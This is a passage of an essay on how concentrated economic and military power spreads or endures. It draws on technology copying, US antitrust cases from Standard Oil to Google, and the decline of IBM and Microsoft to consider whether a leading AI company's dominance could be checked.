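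The delay may have had more to do with markets than with secrecy. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) compared regions of the French Empire that the Napoleonic Wars and blockade had cut off from British trade to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to the regions' own industries. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more and still had more of it in the long run. If secrecy had been the only obstacle, protection from British goods should have made little difference. French spinners could get the machines, but in the more exposed regions they had to compete with cheap British yarn while still learning to use them.

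Historians also disagree about the source of Britain's lead. Berg and Hudson dispute that it came from an elite of skilled artisans and give more weight to Atlantic trade, including the slave trade. If they are right, a rival country could have hired away Britain's best mechanics and still lacked the customers who made British factories profitable.

### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons are much harder to imitate than older ones. They contrast Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. The first German equivalents entered service in 1909, three years after the *Dreadnought*. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli doubt that Chinese fighters perform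 as well as American ones.

Their explanation is complexity. If a machine has 100 parts that all have to be right, and a copier gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole machine works about 90% of the time. With 10,000 parts, it works about once in 22,000 attempts. Real engineers find and fix their mistakes by testing, but that takes years, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli write that extremely minor imperfections can make an entire aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. A copier would not learn from stolen files which imperfections matter.

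Two pairs of weapons are little evidence for a historical trend, and the American bomb was also among the most complex projects of its time. A rival may not need an equal copy. A country with inferior fighters could, for example, build missiles to destroy the other side's aircraft on the ground. China has also kept developing aircraft since Gilli and Gilli wrote. Two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024, though outsiders know little about how good they are.

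Having a working copy may not be enough. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a military innovation takes both money and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, because a navy has to pay for the ships and then rebuild its tactics and careers around pilots. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required less reorganisation, so a rich government with a rigid army could still adopt them. But organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as an indicator of their flexibility, and critics quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would have been better.

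### Chipmaking machines in 2026

Manufacturers of the most advanced chips, including those used for AI, print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

China has parts of a copy of ASML's EUV machines. According to unnamed sources cited in *Former ASML Engineers Secretly Built an EUV Prototype in China* (Dir.bg), former ASML engineers secretly built a prototype there that generates EUV light, partly with components from old ASML machines. It had not yet made any chips, and its optics were particularly weak, but the reported target was to produce its first chips around 2028. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li,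 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, while ASML's machines had light sources of about 250 watts by the late 2010s.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One suggested that China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. ASML's history supports some caution, because it delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006 but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019. A rival copying the technology should be faster, but it has to find substitutes for ASML's suppliers as well as for ASML.

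China is further along with the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A state-owned company has begun producing them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. They need more testing and are far behind ASML's, which first went on sale in the mid-2000s. That gap of about two decades overstates how long copying takes, because for most of that time Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines.

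Export controls gave Chinese firms a reason to stop relying on ASML. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that further restrictions could speed up the development of Chinese rivals, as Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. Fouquet has an obvious interest in selling to China, but Juhász's evidence from the Napoleonic blockade is consistent with his warning.

ASML's customers also depend on it for maintenance, which gives it a power over them that Arkwright never had over Slater. More than 300 of its machines operate in China, and without that maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12–18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that the Dutch government opposes, could end both this maintenance and sales of DUV machines. On 30 November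 2026, negotiators were still discussing whether to add it to the annual defence bill, which could pass in December, according to *EU Warns US Against Coercive Measures on Chip Equipment Makers* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

### Many copies or a small club

Textile technology spread to many countries because local craftsmen could build the machines once somebody showed them how, and because a mill could start small and pay for its own growth. British machine-makers and emigrants also profited from spreading it. Foreign manufacturers could compete without their country first matching Britain's total output.

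When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had well over 100, so the American share of the world's stockpile hardly fell. Yet the Soviet bomb was the beginning of a real check on American power, because even a few usable weapons could threaten terrible damage to America's allies in Europe.

That check was available only to governments that could afford reactors, plutonium plants and scientists. Most others had to live under another state's protection or threat, and the states that already had the bomb shared an interest in keeping it from the rest. The group of nuclear states has stayed small ever since. If China eventually builds a good EUV machine, there will likewise be two suppliers at first instead of one, and other countries will still have to buy from one of them.

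Copying between states also does not disperse power within them. The Soviet bomb made it more dangerous for the United States to attack Stalin's government, but it gave his subjects no new means of removing him.

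## When law breaks up or opens a monopoly

A firm, unlike a sovereign state, normally has a government above it that can order it to give up some of its power. A court can split the firm into separate companies, which lawyers call divestiture or a structural remedy. It can force the firm to license its patents or share its data, so that rivals can use what put the firm ahead. Or it can restrict only the firm's conduct, for instance by banning contracts that shut rivals out.

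In the earlier toy model, a split directly reduces the leader's share, but one of the pieces may grow large again if size still gives an advantage. Forced sharing makes it easier for rivals to catch up, so a leader needs a larger share to sustain its lead. A conduct rule stops the firm from using its size in one particular way, and only while someone checks that the firm complies.

| Case | What the firm dominated | From lawsuit to remedy or ruling | Result |
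|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Oil refining | 4½ years (1906–1911) | Split into 34 companies |
| AT&T, first case | Telephone service and equipment | 7 years (1949–1956) | Free licences to its patents |
| AT&T, second case | Telephone service and equipment | 9 years (1974–1984) | Local networks split off |
| Microsoft | Operating systems for personal computers | 4½ years (1998–2002) | Conduct rules, after a court overturned a break-up |
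| Google search | Web search | 5 years (2020–2025) | Conduct rules and data sharing |
| Google advertising | Tools for selling web advertising | Nearly 4 years (2023–2026) | Conduct rules and data sharing |
| Meta | Social networking, according to the government | 5 years (2020–2025) | Government lost |

### Standard Oil

By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but the owners kept the business together and later put it under a holding company in New Jersey, which had made such companies legal. The federal government sued in 1906. In May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies.

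Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor, so the same people owned all 34 companies. Rockefeller held about a quarter of the shares. According to Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998), his fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to about $900 million in 1913. The break-up didn't necessarily cause this growth. Cars were increasing the demand for petrol, and investors could now see how profitable the separate companies were. But a court can divide a firm without making its owners poorer.

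Standard Oil's successors at first kept mostly to their old territories, and their common owners had little reason to make them compete. They competed more as shares changed hands and the companies expanded into each other's regions. It's hard to say how much of this competition the breakup caused, because Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65% by 1911. New oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had supplied rivals such as Gulf and Texaco.

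Some of Standard Oil's 34 successor companies eventually merged. Exxon and Mobil, which descended from the New Jersey and New York companies, combined in 1999 after regulators made them sell more than 2,400 petrol stations. BP bought the Ohio and Indiana successors. Refining stayed dispersed, and none of these mergers recreated the old monopoly, because the merged companies faced many large rivals, including foreign state-owned ones.

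### Opening Bell's patents

AT&T's Bell System ran about 85% of local telephone facilities in the United States and nearly all long-distance ones. It bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. The government sued in 1949 to separate the two. Under a January 1956 settlement, called a consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of most businesses other than telephones.

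*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examined whether other inventors made more use of Bell's technology in the five years after the decree. Inventors who build on a patent normally cite it in their own, so later citations give a rough measure of follow-on invention. The study matched Bell patents with similar patents owned by others and compared how citations to the two groups changed.

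Free licensing of Bell's patents raised follow-on innovation by about 17%, measured by other inventors' citations of those patents, according to a 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The estimate comes from comparing Bell's patents with matched patents, so it could be misleading if Bell's were about to become more useful than their matches for some other reason. It is still much better evidence than a simple before-and-after count.

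The gain lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, a manufacturer could now use Bell's patents but still had to sell to telephone companies that Bell mostly owned. The decree therefore reduced Bell's lead in technology but did not end its control of the telephone business. An order to share AI models might fail in the same way if one company still controlled the computing power or customers that a rival needed.

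### Splitting the telephone network

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. Long-distance rivals such as MCI had to connect their calls through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T could make this slow, expensive or impossible. In 1982 the company agreed to give up its local networks, and seven regional companies took them over on 1 January 1984. AT&T had about a million employees at the time, but its size did not protect it from being broken up.

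The split removed the motive for obstruction, because a regional company gained nothing by favouring AT&T over MCI. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s, and prices fell sharply. Regulators contributed by making the local companies connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms and by reducing the fees those carriers paid. Local telephone service remained a set of regional monopolies.

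Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that American inventors patented more in telecommunications after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell System. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues more broadly that American antitrust policy opened up computing by forcing IBM to sell hardware and software separately, and that the AT&T break-up left the early commercial internet without a single gatekeeper. However, IBM announced its change in 1969 under the threat of litigation, without a court order. The government dropped its own case against IBM in 1982, after 13 years.

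By the end of 2006, mergers had combined four of the seven regional companies and AT&T itself into one firm, which took the AT&T name. Two others had become part of Verizon. Congress had loosened the rules in 1996, and regulators approved the mergers. Customers were still better off than in 1983, because they could also choose a cable company or a rival mobile network. But breaking up a monopoly by law does not keep power dispersed if the government later lets the pieces merge.

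### Microsoft and the break-up that never happened

Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers when the federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. They accused the company of using contracts and technical tricks to keep computer makers and users away from Netscape's web browser. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for the browser instead of Windows, which would have made it easier for users to switch to another operating system.

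In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up. The judge had held no proper hearing on remedies and had talked to reporters about the case. The appeals court also wanted stronger evidence that the illegal conduct had preserved the monopoly, rather than something lawful.

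The new George W. Bush administration then stopped seeking a break-up. In 2002 a court approved a settlement that required Microsoft to disclose technical information so that rivals' programs could work with Windows, and barred it from punishing computer makers that offered those programs. Parts of the settlement lasted until 2011, and Windows kept its dominant share of personal computers throughout.

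People who think the case still mattered point to companies that came later. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that legal scrutiny discouraged Microsoft from using its browser to crush young web companies such as Google. There is some direct evidence that the settlement restrained Microsoft. In 2007, after Google complained, Microsoft agreed to change Windows Vista so that users could choose another company's program for searching their own files. But desktop search was a minor product, and Google might have succeeded anyway because it had a better search engine and Microsoft didn't control the web.

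The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed several famous monopoly cases in 2003 and found little evidence that the remedies had directly benefited consumers. Nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done to Google without the lawsuit, so the lawsuit's deterrent effect could have been large or close to zero. Its effect on later law is easier to trace, because judges used the appeals court's demand for stronger causal evidence when they refused to break up Google.

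### Google's search engine

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of American web searches, had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google paid Apple, other device makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine under exclusive contracts, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. The contracts brought Google more searches, which gave it data to improve its results and profit to pay for the next contracts.

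Mehta set out his remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. He also ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. A technical committee would help enforce the judgment for six years.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for about 20% of American searches. The government's own economic expert expected a sale to move only 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta also found that Google owed its position partly to lawful advantages, such as better results, and that the government hadn't met the standard from the Microsoft case.

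The government also wanted to ban Google's payments for default placement. Mehta agreed that this might open the market but thought it could backfire. If Apple kept Google as the default because customers preferred it, Google would get the same searches without paying Apple, which had received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google could then use the money to widen its lead. Small browser companies that depended on these payments, such as Mozilla, might go out of business.

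Even these remedies have been carried out slowly. On 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta complained that the data and search results were still not ready for rivals, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. In November the technical committee told him that Google could feasibly supply search results to AI companies while stopping them from using the results to support their models' answers, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*.

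Both sides have appealed. Google says it earned its dominance. The states want a ban on default payments. Without one, they say, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued.

### Advertising tools and social networks

Google also owns DFP, a tool website owners use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where they auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in both kinds of product, and had tied the two together. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell AdX.

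In an opinion unsealed on 16 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that nobody had identified a viable buyer, and that moving comparable systems to a new owner had taken five to eight years. Google could carry out her conduct rules within 15 months. Those rules require Google to let website owners use DFP without AdX and to offer rival tools AdX's bids on the same terms as its own tools. The government's expert estimated that abolishing one of Google's pricing rules would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%.

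Timing also favoured the milder remedy. Brinkema said during the hearings that conduct rules could take effect while Google appealed, but a break-up probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

The Department of Justice (2026) said it had won "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges found Google guilty but let it keep the assets it had used against competitors. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, points to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one practice with another that also favoured it. If it does so again, enforcers will have to detect and challenge each new practice, whereas an independent AdX would have had no reason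 to favour DFP.

The fee and the market shares of rival exchanges will eventually help show who was right, but there is nothing to measure yet. In October the two sides submitted competing drafts of the final order. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* describes their disagreement over who should nominate the monitor and whether Google should have six or twelve months to connect AdX to a rival system. Google plans to appeal.

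Meta, the owner of Facebook, avoided a remedy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently had a monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC argues on appeal that "personal social networking" is a separate market. Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the appeals court will hear this case in January too.

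If Boasberg is right, rivals dispersed Meta's power before the court had to. But a company could also escape a breakup through delay, if a new competitor appears during the years of litigation and weakens the case for undoing an old purchase. American enforcers have now failed in three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

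### Competition from AI as a reason for restraint

AI companies changed the search case between the first trial and the remedies hearing. No witness at the trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing did. Mehta cited the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI as a reason to be less worried about Google's default payments. He thought AI companies were better able to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades.

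Mehta's evidence was mixed. Searches through Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. But no rival had taken market share from Google, and Google's AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5–2%. He also called the AI market "highly competitive", although OpenAI estimated that it held about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. Both could be true if new entrants can catch up quickly, but then the market stays competitive only as long as they keep doing so.

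Brinkema also treated AI as a possible disruptor, though she accepted that it had affected advertising tools less than search. Montoya thinks this reasoning has already failed in search, where AI seems to have strengthened Google. Mehta did say he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover, and there is precedent for doing so. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because ten years of milder ones had not restored competition.

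Both judges considered the danger that Google might extend its dominance to AI. Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini app, although Gemini was far behind ChatGPT at the time. Courts can therefore restrict a firm in a new market before it dominates there, provided it has already broken the law in a related market.

### A state stronger than the firm

All these remedies depended on a government that could make the company obey. Standard Oil could escape Ohio's jurisdiction by moving to another state, but it could not escape federal jurisdiction that way. Courts have few police and no army of their own, so their orders work mainly because companies expect the rest of the government to enforce them.

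The government must also be willing to use its power. Before the 1956 settlement, the Defense Department lobbied against breaking up AT&T, which it relied on for military research. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop a later case against the company. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused, and AT&T agreed to a break-up within a year. In the Microsoft case, the new administration dropped the demand for a break-up in 2001.

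An AI company might escape this control by outgrowing the government or by capturing it, so that officials serve the company they are supposed to regulate. Outgrowing the government would depend on speed. Suppose a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, as in Davidson's earlier example, and doubles it every year. In the five years that the search case took to reach a remedy, its capital would grow to $32 trillion, or 8% of the $400 trillion that the rest of the world had at the start. The government would still be facing a much smaller opponent, even though the court acted late. If the company's capital doubled every month, as in Davidson's faster case, it would probably overtake everyone else before a trial began.

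Capture would not require such growth. Frey cites the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute rising concentration in American industry more to incumbents' lobbying for favourable rules than to unavoidable economies of scale. A government that used one company's AI for its defence, tax collection and police would also have the same reason to protect that company as the Defense Department had to protect Bell. It could be even more dependent, because Bell's engineers could have kept working under a new owner, whereas an AI company might be able to switch its systems off.

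The main reply is that governments can see a company becoming too strong and have the means to stop it. A company cannot easily hide huge data centres and factories, which need land, electricity, chips and permits, and its executives live where the police can arrest them. A government that felt threatened would not have to wait for an antitrust trial. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Jack Ma, who controlled the company, had recently criticised the regulators in public.

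This reply is strong against a company that grows openly over several years. It is weaker if the company's main advantage is a model that it uses internally, since officials may not know how capable the model is. American antitrust law may also give them no grounds to act, because it does not prohibit winning a monopoly with a better product. Stopping such a company would then require a new law from Congress or presidential emergency powers that courts might not allow.

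A government that can stop any company within days is itself very powerful. Frey writes that officials in China apply antitrust law selectively and favour politically reliable conglomerates. If a government seized a dominant AI company's models and kept them, the company would lose its power, but nobody outside the government would gain any.

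## When a new technology displaces a dominant firm

A dominant firm can also lose its position without a court order if a new technology makes whatever it controls cheap or unnecessary. Cable and mobile networks did this to the local telephone monopolies that the AT&T break-up had left in place. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process "creative destruction". *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) describes several waves of it in the first twenty years of the personal computer industry.

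A firm can lose its dominance without losing any customers. Suppose it has 90% of a market worth 100 a year, and a new technology opens a market worth 900 a year, of which the firm wins 5%. It still sells as much of its old product as before, but its share of the two markets together is 13.5%. IBM and Microsoft both lost much of their power over computing in roughly this way.

### Why leaders respond late

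A dominant firm can fail to copy a promising new product even though it usually has more money, engineers and customers than its challengers. One reason is *cannibalisation*, which means that the new product would take sales from the firm's old one.

Suppose the leading firm's old product earns 100 a year. A new product would earn 60 a year for whichever firm sold it, but would reduce the old product's profit by 40. Developing it would cost the equivalent of 30 a year. A start-up would develop it because it would gain 60, but the leader would not, because it would gain only 20 after the loss on its old product.

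The leader's calculation changes if it expects the start-up to launch, because it will lose the 40 whatever it does. If launching first would keep the start-up out, the leader gains the full 60 by doing so. Economists call this motive to launch early *preemption*. Since cannibalisation gives the leader a reason to wait, only evidence can show which matters more.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured both motives among makers of hard disks. Between 1981 and 1998, the disks in desktop computers shrank from 5.25 inches across to 3.5, and makers of the larger disks had to decide whether to switch. In Igami's model, each of these firms decides every year whether to leave the industry, carry on as before or pay to adopt the new disks, while trying to anticipate its rivals' choices. He estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and inferred the cost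 of adoption from the firms' actual choices. He then simulated the industry without cannibalisation by splitting each incumbent into one company that made old disks and another free to make new ones.

Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants in adopting the new disks. In the working-paper version, Igami (2013) put this figure at 51% and found that the gap would have been 59% wider if incumbents had ignored the chance to preempt rivals. He also estimated that adoption cost incumbents less than half what it cost entrants, though the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry. Across all disk generations in his data, only about half the incumbents ever adopted the next generation, and those that did adopted it about two years after the entrants.

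These results come from one industry and depend on a model that assumes every firm correctly foresaw demand. Igami therefore could not test whether incumbents were late partly because they misjudged the new disks more than entrants did.

Dominant firms may also respond late because their old and new businesses need to use the same reputation or sales force in incompatible ways. For example, a bank known for its caution can't put its name on a risky lending business without worrying its depositors, even if a separate division runs it. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012), Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson argue that this kind of conflict held back IBM and Microsoft, although both were very well managed.

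### IBM and the personal computer

In the late 1960s IBM had roughly 70% of the American market for general-purpose computers. Its main customers were the computer departments of large organisations, which paid high prices for reliable machines that could run their old programs. Hobbyists bought the first personal computers in the 1970s, and IBM took little interest until office workers started buying them too, often to run an early spreadsheet called VisiCalc.

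IBM's normal way of designing products had recently worked badly in a new market. Its response to a popular smaller computer from a rival, DEC, became a compromise between IBM's divisions, and most customers rejected it. So in 1980 the chief executive gave a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, about a year to produce a personal computer, and he protected the group from the other divisions. Any manager who objected to the group's plans had to travel to headquarters, possibly the next day, to defend the objection, and for a year nobody objected.

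IBM's Boca Raton group bought the processor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first contacted it. The group published technical details so that other companies could make compatible software and parts, and it sold the computer through shops such as Sears. IBM officially forecast just over 200,000 sales, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the division had more than $4 billion in revenue, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

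As the personal computer division grew, it came into conflict with the rest of IBM. Salespeople lost commissions when their customers bought from Sears. When a cheap home model, the PCjr, sold badly in 1984, mainframe managers worried that customers would doubt the reliability of everything IBM made. In January 1985 IBM ended the division's independence.

IBM's other divisions gained a say in each new personal computer, so its models came out later than its competitors' and carried high prices. Compaq and others sold compatible machines, known as clones, for less, and Compaq was the first to use Intel's new 80386 processor. IBM tried to regain control with a proprietary design, which its mainframe managers liked because it would help personal computers use data held on large systems. Few buyers wanted that ability yet, and in 1988 the clone makers agreed on a rival standard.

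IBM's share of personal computers sold worldwide fell from 12.3% in 1986 to 8.6% in 1996, according to industry figures that Igami reproduces. Losing control of the PC standard hurt IBM more, because from the early 1990s software companies wrote mainly for Microsoft Windows, regardless of who made the computer.

Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM was bound to lose its technical leadership once the personal computer division lost its independence. They admit that it would be extremely difficult to work out what would have happened otherwise. Even an independent division would have faced clone makers that could buy the same processors and software.

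IBM's mainframe business outlived its leadership in personal computers. About a decade after IBM launched its personal computer, its mainframes began to face serious competition, mostly from makers of minicomputers and workstations. The company lost about $8 billion in 1993, recovered largely by selling services, and sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005. It remains a large company and still makes mainframes.

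### Microsoft, the web and the phone

Microsoft later fought hard to stop web browsers from weakening Windows, but at first it didn't see them as a threat. In April 1994 Microsoft employees proposed that the company make a browser, and senior managers turned them down. Bill Gates doubited that anyone could make much money from software based on open internet standards. Windows had about 100 million users, while only 4–6 million people were connected to any wide-area network, and Microsoft was already preparing its own closed online service, MSN. But a few employees kept working on the web in secret. They persuaded Gates to spend an evening exploring it in April 1995, and a month later he wrote a memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", that changed the company's priorities. By then Netscape had a large lead in browsers.

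Microsoft built up an internet division of 4,500 people, and after about two and a half years its browser, Internet Explorer, nearly matched Netscape's in quality. Microsoft also required computer makers to supply Internet Explorer with Windows, under contracts that later led to the antitrust case. It paid many internet providers to distribute only its browser. The largest provider, AOL, wanted a place on the Windows desktop instead of money. Microsoft agreed, although this helped a direct competitor of its own online service, MSN.

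More than 90% of web users had Internet Explorer by the early 2000s, but its success had caused a conflict inside Microsoft. The browser team wanted it to run on every computer, including Apple's and those with old versions of Windows, while the Windows team wanted it to give people a reason to buy the latest version of Windows. Once Microsoft was clearly catching up with Netscape, it put the Windows managers in charge of the browser, and many employees who had pushed for the web left the company.

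Bresnahan and colleagues do not call this decision a mistake, because it protected Windows and Microsoft Office, "the two largest profit streams ever created". But it left search, online shopping and social networking mostly to other companies. Microsoft controlled the browser that most people used to reach Google, but not Google's search engine, which ran on Google's own computers.

Microsoft entered the smartphone market early. Its software ran on about 12% of the smartphones sold in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. Google released Android the following year and let phone makers use it for free, because it expected to earn money from advertising, while Microsoft charged phone makers for each copy of its software. In 2010 Microsoft introduced a new phone operating system that could not run apps made for its earlier one, and by then developers were mostly writing for the iPhone and Android.

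Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for more than $7 billion and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year. By 2016 its share of new smartphones was below 1%. But most personal computers still ran Windows, and in 2024 Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion.

### One concentration after another

Each of these technologies weakened an old leader, but a few other companies soon dominated the new market.

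| New technology | Old leader | New leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM, with roughly 70% of general-purpose computers in the United States in the late 1960s | Microsoft, whose Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers in 1998 |
| Web | Microsoft | Google, with about 90% of American searches by the time of the 2024 antitrust ruling |
| Smartphone | Microsoft | Google and Apple, whose software ran on more than 99% of smartphones sold in 2017 |

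The new markets became concentrated because network effects and economies of scale still applied. Anyone could put up a website without Microsoft's permission, but people still wanted to join the social network their friends used, and advertisers wanted to reach the largest audience.

The hard disk industry followed a similar path after the period Igami studied. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that the number of global makers fell from a dozen to three within 20 years. Their simulations suggested that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

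Still, power over computing is less concentrated than it was when IBM had no equal. Langlois notes in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that, apart from Saudi Arabia's oil company, the world's most valuable businesses are American technology companies. These companies can partly restrain each other because each controls something that others need. Google, for example, pays Apple for default placement of its search engine, which shows that even a dominant company may have to bargain. This mutual restraint partly reverses the earlier concentration, but it does much less for small app developers, who still have to accept Apple's and Google's terms to reach nearly all smartphone users.

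### Who can build the substitute

A dominant firm can be displaced only if people outside its control can invent a substitute, pay for its development and get it to customers. Netscape's founders built on work from the European physics laboratory where the web began and from the University of Illinois, where students and staff had written an early browser. Netscape raised money on the stock market in August 1995. Microsoft could not prevent either step, but it won largely by making it harder for Netscape to reach customers.

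The Soviet Union had enough scientists but gave them little chance to act independently. Frey describes Zelenograd, a city near Moscow that Nikita Khrushchev's government meant to be a Soviet Silicon Valley. Moscow officials directed its research, whereas a Californian engineer whose employer rejected an idea could join a start-up or found one. The Soviet Union's failure to exploit the computer revolution hurt it partly because the United States, which it did not control, could pull ahead. With no foreign rivals, the Soviet state might have stagnated for much longer without being displaced.

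Outsiders can also lose independence while competition still looks lively. Frey argues that non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining or founding rival firms for a time, discourage American engineers from starting companies. He also notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups. These investments help fund the start-ups' development, but they also give the established companies a share of the gains if one of the start-ups displaces them.

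Sometimes a dominant firm develops the technology that replaces its own products. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of compatible computers that let customers move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs. All the managers of IBM's existing computer lines opposed it, but senior management overruled them. The System/360 brought in more revenue than any other line of computers for more than two decades. The conflict was easier to settle than the later one over personal computers, presumably because the System/360 suited the same customers and sales force as the machines it replaced.

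A leader that replaces its own technology may still help its rivals. HMS *Dreadnought*, for instance, made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's. Britain had many more of these than Germany, so it lost part of its advantage and had to outbuild Germany again to stay ahead.

Suppose only the leader can develop the new product worth 60 from the earlier example. Launching it would gain the leader 20 at a cost of 30, so the leader shelves the invention and stays dominant. If a start-up could also develop the product, the leader has a reason to launch first, and it loses its position only if it launches too late. An AI company that led in automated research might find most substitutes for its own products before anyone else.

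## Concentrations that lasted, and what history can show

The American nuclear monopoly, Standard Oil, AT&T's telephone system and IBM's lead in computing all ended or weakened. Other concentrations have lasted for centuries or are still growing, and any estimate of how often power disperses has to include them.

### The gap in income

The Industrial Revolution made Britain, and later the rest of Western Europe and North America, much richer than most other countries. The Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, estimates output per person after adjusting for inflation and local prices. Its 2020 release puts Britain's output at $4,332 per person in 1850, about five times China's $858. By 1973 the ratio was nearly 13 to 1 ($19,168 against $1,513). China then grew quickly, but in 2018 Britain's $38,058 was still almost three times China's $13,102.

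The early figures are rough because no official statistics fully covered GDP before 1900, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. Guthmann argues that the Maddison data overstate growth after 1950 relative to growth from 1820 to 1950. But no plausible error could account for the whole 13 to 1 gap.

A few late industrialisers caught up completely. South Korea produced a ninth as much per person as Britain in 1960 and about the same amount in 2018. Many other countries fell further behind. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) found that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950.

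Britain lost its lead to the United States. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) revised the British and American figures to fit a direct comparison of the two economies around 1909. According to Our World in Data, the revised figures show that the United States drew level in about 1880 and was 26% ahead by 1907–09. So the leader changed within about a century, while the gap between rich and poor countries kept growing.

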